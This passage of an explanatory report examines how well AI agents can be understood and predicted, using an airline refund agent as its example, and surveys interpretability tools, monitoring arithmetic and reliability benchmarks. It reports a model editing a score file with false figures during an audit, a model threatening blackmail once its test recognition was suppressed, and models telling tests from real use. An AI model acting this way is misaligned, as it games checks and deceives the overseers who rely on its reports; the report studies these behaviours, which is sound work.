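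The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model partway through its later training, then compared the features active on the test scenarios at an early stage and at the end. Several of the ten features that had increased most were related to fake or fictional content. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns connected with recognising a test. In some settings, the model became more willing to help with misuse or to go along with a scenario that led it towards bad behaviour. Even in the worst case, it misbehaved no more than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement over those models.

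People who rely on test scores alone would miss this finding. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test would not solve the problem, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It thinks it more likely that recognising a test makes ethical principles more salient, but it describes its experiments as "far from airtight".

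In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced another method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word later on, whether or not it ever does so. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ for those at the final layer, at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t alters h_final,t′. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. A researcher multiplies the activations by J_ℓ, passes the result through the model's normal output step to get a score for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, and reads those with the highest scores.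 The method is called the Jacobian lens because a table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.

The words often name intermediate steps that appear nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. The pattern was therefore part of the calculation and not just a by-product.

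The patterns that the lens picks up account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in this way, the model called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Refusing a refund on a basic economy ticket may be as routine for an airline's agent as continuing a Spanish text is for the model. If so, the lens might show little about why the agent refused.

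Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which an email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this test. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these words and related ones, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This supports the system card's finding with a different method.

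The method has also been of some use in auditing a model before release. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. An ordinary log would have recorded the edit, but the lens added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake. Anthropic more recently reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

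Almost all of this work comes from one company that studied its own models. In one important exception, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims about the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. An airline that rents a closed model through another company's service cannot do the same, because it never receives the activations.

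### From a single output to an agent's whole run

Each of these methods explains how a model processes one stretch of text. But a complaint about an agent usually concerns the result of many such stretches, and of what the tools and the database returned in between. Zhu and colleagues accept that existing techniques work well on an agent's separate parts, but doubt that explaining the parts is enough to explain the whole agent.

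Delayed errors are one reason. In their example, an error limits the agent's later reasoning, then affects its choice of tool, and causes a visible failure seven steps after the original error. At the airline, an agent might misread a booking date at step 3, rule out a free cancellation at step 5, look up the wrong fare rule at step 7 and refuse the refund at step 10. An attribution graph for step 10 could correctly show that the refusal followed from the fare rule, but the investigator would still have to trace the error back to the misread date. If a rebooking took forty tool calls and the text averaged 2,000 words per call, an interpretability tool that read every word at 50 layers would produce four million readings.

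Memory makes this harder. An agent may act on a note that it saved weeks earlier, and few tools show which notes an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. The airline's agent might refuse a refund because an old note wrongly describes the customer as uninsured. Its activations would accurately show that the model represented the customer as "uninsured" during the refusal, but that wouldn't help an investigator find the mistake. The same problem arises if the false information comes from another agent. If several agents run on models from different companies, there may be no single investigator who can see inside all of them.

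Even combining the evidence is hard, because one method gives weights on words, another gives a list of active features, and the log gives a list of actions. Zhu and colleagues know of no common scale for deciding whether a failure came mainly from misreading a document or from choosing the wrong tool. SHAP, a popular technique for dividing the credit for a result among a system's inputs, does not solve this, because it compares results across combinations in which some inputs are missing. That is reasonable for a classifier that uses fare class, insurance and booking time. But if a researcher removes the part of an agent that reads the reservation, the other parts have nothing to work on, and the comparison is meaningless.

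Another proposal is for the model to teach users how it works, in a conversation adapted to what each user already knows. Zhu and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on which questions the user asks, so two employees could get different explanations of the same refusal. They recommend building tools that trace causes across the whole system, and judging those tools by whether they help people predict and prevent failures.

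### Ten bad actions in a million

Some developers hope to check every action an agent takes with a probe or similar detector that reads the model's internal activity. Because bad actions are rare, even a very accurate detector could raise more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose an airline's agents take a million actions in a month, and ten of those actions are bad. A detector that catches 99 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones will probably catch all ten, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If an employee spends ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all will take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

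The detector still makes the search for bad actions a hundred times easier, because one in 1,000 flagged actions is bad, compared with one in 100,000 of all actions. If a second check had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, applying it to the flagged actions would leave about 100 false alarms and still catch nearly all the bad actions. However, an odd but innocent request, such as a refund to a dead passenger's sister, may well set off both checks.

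Interrupting the agent at every alarm would be much more disruptive than reviewing the alarms afterwards. If the detector's mistakes are independent from step to step, about a third of harmless forty-step tasks would set off at least one false alarm. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000.

The airline would also find it hard to confirm that the detector catches 99 per cent of bad actions. A tester would need to see it catch about 300 in a row to be 95 per cent confident of that rate. At ten bad actions a month, this would take two and a half years, even if the airline knew about every one. Testers therefore have to use staged examples, and a detector that performs well on those may do worse on real ones.

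An audit before release can tolerate far more false alarms than a system that checks every action. Auditors want to know whether the model has a bad tendency at all, so they can follow up a few dozen leads by hand and try to reproduce the behaviour. Internal methods are currently better suited to audits than to constant monitoring.

### How much assurance should anyone expect?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability will ever do more than supply leads for further investigation. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that models were becoming powerful faster than people were learning to understand them, and that it would be unacceptable to remain ignorant of how they work once they become central to the economy and national security. He wanted interpretability to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably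 by 2027.

Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a more modest aim, moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to developing methods that help with specific safety problems. It would judge these methods by their performance on measurable "proxy tasks". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of this approach on the LessWrong forum, cites as an example the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised a rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to 8 per cent. The audit did not require a full account of how the model works. The review also compares the model to a person who lies for gain, which goes further than Anthropic's evidence.

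Nanda is similarly cautious about the Jacobian lens. In his commentary, he calls the research fantastic and wants to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models, mostly to suggest explanations that auditors might have missed. But he expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". Gurnee and colleagues also describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it can identify only concepts that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary.

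Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests, since Amodei was describing what people will need and Nanda what they have. They differ mainly over how much a clean result could ever be worth. If an internal audit finds a suspicious pattern, and changing that pattern changes the behaviour, the developer has strong evidence of a problem. When an audit finds nothing, a problem may still lie in the large part of the model's activity that nobody can read. The evidence so far justifies Nanda's caution, and no developer should treat a clean internal audit as proof that an agent is safe. Still, the argument for urgency has grown stronger since 2025. If models can increasingly tell tests from real use, behavioural tests become less trustworthy, and looking inside the model is one of the few ways to find out by how much.

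### Agents that are readable by design

An alternative is to build a system whose decisions people can follow from the start, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged for high-stakes uses. The classic example is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each path. Ordinary trees need data in neat columns, so they cannot process the text of a customer's email. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) handle such text with an Agentic Classification Tree, in which each question is a plain sentence that a language model answers.

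The method finds the questions by trial and error. It starts with a generic question and uses it to split a set of labelled examples into two groups. It then measures how mixed each group is using Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. Suppose an airline has 100 past requests, 50 of which deserved a refund. Their impurity is 0.5. The question "Did the customer book within the last 24 hours?" might give a "yes" group of 40 requests, of which 36 deserved a refund, and a "no" group of 60, of which 14 did. The impurities are 0.18 and 0.36, so the question lowers the weighted average impurity from 0.5 to about 0.29. The method then gives a language model the examples that fell in the wrong group and uses it to generate a better question. It keeps the best question it finds and repeats the process on each group.

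Grari and colleagues tested the tree on five tasks with four language models. On film reviews it was as accurate as the best prompting method, at about 95 per cent, and on spam it was slightly better, at 99 per cent. In diagnosing tuberculosis from patients' descriptions, it averaged 72.8 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for the best prompting method. Two older techniques that use word frequencies and no language model scored higher, at about 79 and 80 per cent, but their rules are hard to read. Each patient's description went through about three questions on average, so a doctor could check the whole path in a minute. The questions covered five of the symptoms in standard medical lists and missed four, including chest pain.

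At the airline, a tree like this would show the complaints employee which answer led to the refusal, and the customer could dispute that answer. But the language model still answers each question, and nobody can fully explain its answers. If the model wrongly answers no when asked whether a message shows that the customer was too ill to fly, the employee can find the error but not its cause. The path through the tree also stays readable only if the questions are few and simple.

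The biggest drawback is that the system can do less. Despite its name, the Agentic Classification Tree only sorts texts into two classes and takes no actions. It could decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, but it could not find her another route home through three airports, because nobody can write out in advance the questions that such a search will raise. An airline could use a tree to decide refund eligibility and leave the conversation and the rebooking to an agent. The refund decision would then be readable, but the forty tool calls of the rebooking would be as hard to explain as before.

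## How predictable are today's agents?

An airline that cannot explain its agent's last decision may still be able to predict the next one. It could do this if the agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, if its stated confidence falls when it is likely to fail, or if an outsider can forecast how it will do on a task it has never tried. Agents built on recent models repeat their results more often than not, but their stated confidence is only weakly related to which tasks they got wrong. Outsiders have had some success in forecasting how language models will answer new questions, but there is much less evidence about agents that act over many steps.

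### Running the same task again

The most detailed measurements come from a group at Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, using twelve metrics that cover consistency, robustness (whether the agent copes with changed conditions), predictability and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does). They use "predictability" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean only whether the agent's confidence matches its results.

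Outcome consistency is measured by running each task several times and recording p, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

Suppose two airline agents each handle 80 per cent of refund requests correctly. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 requests out of 100 and fails on the other 20, so it scores 1. The erratic agent succeeds on each request four times out of five, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The airline can test the steady agent to find the 20 requests it gets wrong, then send those to its staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which might give different answers to two passengers with identical tickets.

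The score has to be read alongside accuracy, because accuracy determines the lowest score an agent can get, which is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy and 0.81 at 95 per cent. Using only five runs per task also inflates an erratic agent's score. If each run independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected score is about 0.49 rather than 0.36, because the agent will succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each run would average 0.2.

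An early draft of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same result, so the erratic agent would have scored 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's current results, explains the correction and credits four readers with finding the mistake. The consistency scores of 30 to 75 per cent that circulated with the draft are therefore out of date.

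The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The other set, from τ-bench, takes place in a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions, simulated faults such as time-outs, and changed formats, for example by giving a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

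These tests used a temperature of zero wherever the developer allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Results still varied. Busy servers do not always carry out calculations in the same order, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words.

On the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can score high by failing consistently. This largely explains why the least accurate agent, which succeeded on only 17 per cent of tasks, scored 0.80. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. The cost of a task also varied between runs, especially on GAIA.

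Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always use the same one. An airline that moves its agent to a larger model may therefore get more refunds right but find the remaining mistakes harder to predict.

Rewording instructions lowered agents' success rates more than technical faults did. The tracker divides an agent's success rate under each disturbance by its normal rate. Under faults, 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more. When requests contained typing errors or casual phrasing, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the worst-affected agent lost almost a quarter of its usual successes. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, where the tools allow only a few sensible responses. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web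 search. Testing with only carefully worded requests may therefore tell an airline most of what it needs to know about its agent, but it probably won't be enough for a company that uses one for open-ended research.

### Confidence as a warning

An erratic agent would be less of a problem if it warned of its failures. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had succeeded. They judged these ratings in three ways.

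Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The expected calibration error measures the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group of tasks with similar confidence, then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower Brier scores are better, but the paper subtracts them from 1 so that higher is better for all its metrics.

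The measures can disagree. Suppose three agents each handle 100 refund requests and get 80 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every request | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 95% on every request | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 90% on the 80 successes, 40% on the 20 failures | 0.16 | 1 | 0.04 |

The agent that always reports 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a manager decide which refund requests to check. The agent in the bottom row has the worst calibration, yet staff could catch all 20 mistakes by checking every request with a confidence below 50 per cent.

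Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, are noticeably better calibrated than older ones, meaning they estimate their overall success rate more accurately. On GAIA, discrimination, the ability to pick out which tasks they failed, has not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has become worse.

The evidence from the airline tasks is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved there, but they also found that most models would have been no more accurate if they had left out the tasks on which they were least confident than if they had left out tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a gain, and it was modest. Both findings could be true if discrimination has risen from a very low level, but 26 tasks are too few to tell. On the tracker's overall table, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate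 agent, which succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks, has the lowest score.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration was better on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

Asking the agent is only one way to get a warning. A separate model could judge the whole run, or a developer could train a predictor on the model's internal activity. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because most customers of a closed model have no access to its internals and would find the alternatives slow or expensive. Their results show what an ordinary airline could get from its agent, and a developer may be able to do better. The airline would also need the warning before the agent acts. If a confidence score of 30 per cent arrives after the agent has cancelled a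 ticket, staff can check the case, but the passenger may already have lost her seat.

### Has reliability kept up with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues compare agents overall by averaging their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Across 24 months of model releases, this overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. The gain was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Recent models break rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on the airline tasks.

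The gain in reliability looks larger when measured by the distance from a perfect score. The least reliable agent on the tracker has an overall score of 0.69 and the most reliable has 0.87, so the shortfall is 0.31 for the first and 0.13 for the second, or more than half smaller. The same two agents have failure rates of 83 and 25 per cent, a difference of more than two-thirds. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than a graph of the raw scores suggests.

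The paper lists other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent used only one scaffold per benchmark, although it might behave quite differently with another. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. The zero temperature setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use, where some randomness can improve accuracy. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and they blocked access to both for the final version. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

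Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents show. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument in reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that never fails is trivially consistent and can always be fully confident, but say current agents are far from that point. However, their metrics are less independent of accuracy than they claim. Once an agent succeeds on more than half its tasks, further gains in accuracy raise the lowest consistency score it can get and tend to improve its Brier score. This makes the small overall gain in reliability more striking, since better accuracy alone should have produced some of it.

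Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. The paper's answer is that users can drop or reweight any metric that does not suit their purpose. An airline using an agent for refunds would presumably keep outcome consistency and care much less about whether the agent always looks up the fare before the insurance.

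In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how their group might be wrong. If accuracy becomes high enough, people may tolerate the few failures that remain, however unpredictable they are. They put the necessary level at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also point out that a straight line through the results available at the time would reach perfect reliability in three years. The group does not believe that forecast, because it expects the step from 90 to 99 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. This is a plausible guess, but two years of data cannot confirm it.

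### Forecasting success on a new task

When an airline wants to use its agent for a new kind of request, the model's average benchmark score gives the same forecast for every request, easy or hard. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to forecast success on individual questions.

Researchers drew up 18 scales for rating the difficulty of a question, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Most describe an ability or a field of knowledge that the question requires, such as logical reasoning or natural science. One describes how unusual the question is, and another how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because ten simple additions need no more mathematical skill than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every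 scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people who rated a sample.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale. A model with an ability of 4 is expected to answer half the questions at level 4 correctly. One small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Typical questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of simple mathematical problems, demand 2 or less on those scales, and the model answered 90.5 per cent of GSM8K correctly. Typical questions from a set of hard olympiad problems demand around 4 or 5, and the model answered 13.3 per cent of that set correctly.

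For more exact forecasts, they trained a small statistical model for each language model. It takes a question's ratings, including one for how easily the answer could be guessed, and gives a probability that the language model will answer correctly. Its discrimination averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on kinds of task missing from its training data, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A score of 0.75 means that, given one question the language model will get right and one it will get wrong, the forecast assigns the first a higher probability three times out of four. The calibration error rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. Two rival methods, which worked directly from the text of the questions, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks.

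These results show that an outsider can forecast a model's success without understanding how it works internally. The forecasts were also better than the agents' ratings of their own work, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues say that a language model's own uncertainty estimates are generally no better than outside forecasts.

But they tested language models that answered questions, and in their 2025 preprint Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a modest number of their benchmarks involve agent-like work. Everything that makes a question difficult is there before the model starts. A refund request, however, may look simple until the agent finds two bookings under the same name, or the customer asks for a voucher five times. The airline could rate incoming emails by how many policy clauses they involve and how unusual they are, which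 would probably help, but the ratings would miss difficulties that appear only after the agent starts work.

### Failures without a pattern

If an agent fails in the same way every time, testers can find the fault and work around it. Failures that vary from run to run are harder to deal with. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between the two changes as models reason for longer. They split a model's error into two parts:

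error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a passenger is owed €100. An agent that always pays €80 has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that pays €80 half the time and €120 the other half also has a squared error of 400, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

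The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so to check whether difficulty alone explained this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although both groups succeeded about equally often.

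Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic than smaller models' errors on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of question.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum user RobertM objects that incoherence measures only the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, and RobertM sees no reason to infer that such a model would not work against people's interests. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues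 that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

RobertM also says that the paper assumes away models that deliberately deceive people. Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, replies that deception fits the framework, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, which would count as bias. This answers the objection about definitions, but the paper's tests do not show that such models are unlikely, because they used tasks with clear correct answers, where a model had little to gain from deception. The paper warns that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal.

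The critics' objections do less to weaken a more modest conclusion about testing. If failures on long tasks vary from run to run, one successful rebooking is weak evidence that the agent will complete the next one, and a tester who sees a failure may be unable to reproduce it. The models in the study date from 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Repetition can remove some of this variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An airline could run each refund decision five times and follow the majority. If each run of the erratic agent has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. The steady agent would not improve, because it would fail on the same 20 requests in all five runs. The airline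 would also have to take the vote before the agent acts, because an action such as cancelling a ticket can't be repeated to compare results.

### How errors add up

If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of steps will complete about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks without a mistake. It would need to succeed on about 99.9 per cent of steps to complete 90 per cent of them.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is always shorter. In May 2026, METR's published 50 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers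 measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The length of task a model can handle can depend heavily on the success rate required. If a model were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about five hours and a 99 per cent horizon of only 14 minutes. These figures follow from the assumption and are not METR's measurements, but they show why "16 hours" is a poor description of the work a company could leave to the model unattended, since the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

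Both calculations are too pessimistic for an agent that can correct its mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs half of them, only 0.5 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 61 per cent. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance is about 90 per cent. A small improvement in recovery can therefore raise the chance of completing a long rebooking as much as a large improvement in accuracy at each step.

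Agents scored high for fault robustness in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but this is limited evidence that they recover well from technical failures, because few of the faults may have reached them. The researchers injected faults into 20 per cent of calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. If the software worked that way, only about 2 per cent of calls would have reached the agent as errors.

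Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9 per cent of steps in nine rebookings out of ten, but on only about 91 per cent in the tenth, perhaps because the itinerary involves an unfamiliar partner airline. It still averages 99 per cent per step, but it would complete about 81 per cent of 100-step rebookings, compared with 37 per cent if errors were independent. Nearly all the difficult rebookings would fail, so the airline could send them to staff if it learned to recognise them.

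An agent's recovery from an error depends on noticing it. A failed tool call returns an error message, but a misread booking date does not. Some errors cannot be fixed by the time the agent notices them. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to accumulate over a task unless something actively corrects it, and point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues list the rate at which errors grow over long tasks as an open question. Until someone measures that rate for the task at hand, an airline cannot safely use its agent's success with ten-step refunds to predict how it will handle a hundred-step rebooking.

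## Must an agent be understood before deployment, or is a good track record enough?

An airline could test its refund agent on thousands of requests and find that it almost always decides correctly, without knowing why. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists were debating whether that is good enough before today's agents existed, mostly about programs that diagnose diseases or predict crime. Some hold that nobody should impose a serious decision on a person without being able to explain it. Others reply that people rely on many things they cannot explain, including medicines and each other, because these have proved reliable. A track record can justify a good deal of reliance, but simple arithmetic limits how much, and several features of agents lower the limit further.

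### The case for understanding

Companies often deploy a model that nobody can understand and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this practice is misleading. The second model imitates the first one's outputs, and unless it does so perfectly, in which case the company could use it in place of the original, its explanations must sometimes be wrong. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, a customer who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is among the 10 per cent that are false.

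An explanation can also match the output and give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model built to explain the program could match its predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A black prisoner would then read that the program predicted his arrest because of his race, although it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, of depending on race.

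COMPAS has other faults that are hard to see from outside. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if 1 per cent of entries are wrong, more than half the forms will contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes in the forms have affected bail decisions. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge who could read the model would see at once. Judges have to allow for this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know about it.

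The people affected by a decision have their own claim to understand it, and European data protection law already recognises a version of this claim. If the airline tells a customer that it refused her refund because she had no insurance, she can produce her insurance certificate. But if it tells her only that its agent is right 99 per cent of the time, she has nothing to dispute, because that figure can be true even if the agent was wrong about her.

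Understanding an agent also helps people judge when it will stop performing as well as it has in the past. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines and isn't direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Such a network can do well in every test at the hospitals that supplied its data, then fail at a hospital with different equipment. More testing at the original hospitals would make people more confident in the network without revealing this problem.

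Another network, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care, so a system should be tested for one specific decision and used only for that. This is good advice, but someone has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is different from deciding who can go home, and in this case the odd pattern about asthma revealed the problem.

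### The case for a track record

Medicine also provides the best argument on the other side. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the control group.

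When people know little about causes, a careful trial is better evidence than a convincing account of the mechanism. On this view, a rule that always favours explainable programs over more accurate ones will harm patients whose diseases the explainable programs miss.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She needs evidence that the program is reliable, but she doesn't need to see inside it. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result merely reflects a quirk of the model. The history of earlier successes and failures and expert judgement also count as evidence. An airline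 could collect all of this for a refund agent.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency tools solve the problem. A tool that displays how an opaque program works is usually another program, so its users need a reason to trust the tool as well. This is close to Rudin's complaint about after-the-fact explanations. Rudin would replace the opaque model with one that people can read, whereas Durán and Jongsma would keep it and rely on evidence that it is reliable. Their objection is much weaker against a model that is readable from the start, because it needs no second program to explain it.

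Even a reliable result does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the program's result and are trying to be safe, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

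Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that an opaque program can conceal choices of this kind. If it recommends chemotherapy, the recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and the patient cannot find out whether she agrees with that judgement. A refund agent might likewise tend to doubt medical excuses, even though nobody at the airline chose this tendency or would defend it.

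Véliz and colleagues also argue that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine a program that diagnoses the severity of cancer in a town with a toxic factory. In doubtful cases, it correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis for people who live nearby. The factory then closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program keeps giving the same diagnoses. Some patients have unnecessary operations, which are hard to identify because nobody can observe that a tumour would have stayed harmless. The aspirin comparison is weak here because aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many programs change as they receive new information.

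The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary in one passage, although their main argument is that doctors can do without it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their critics' main concerns included the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

### Do people get away with a lower standard?

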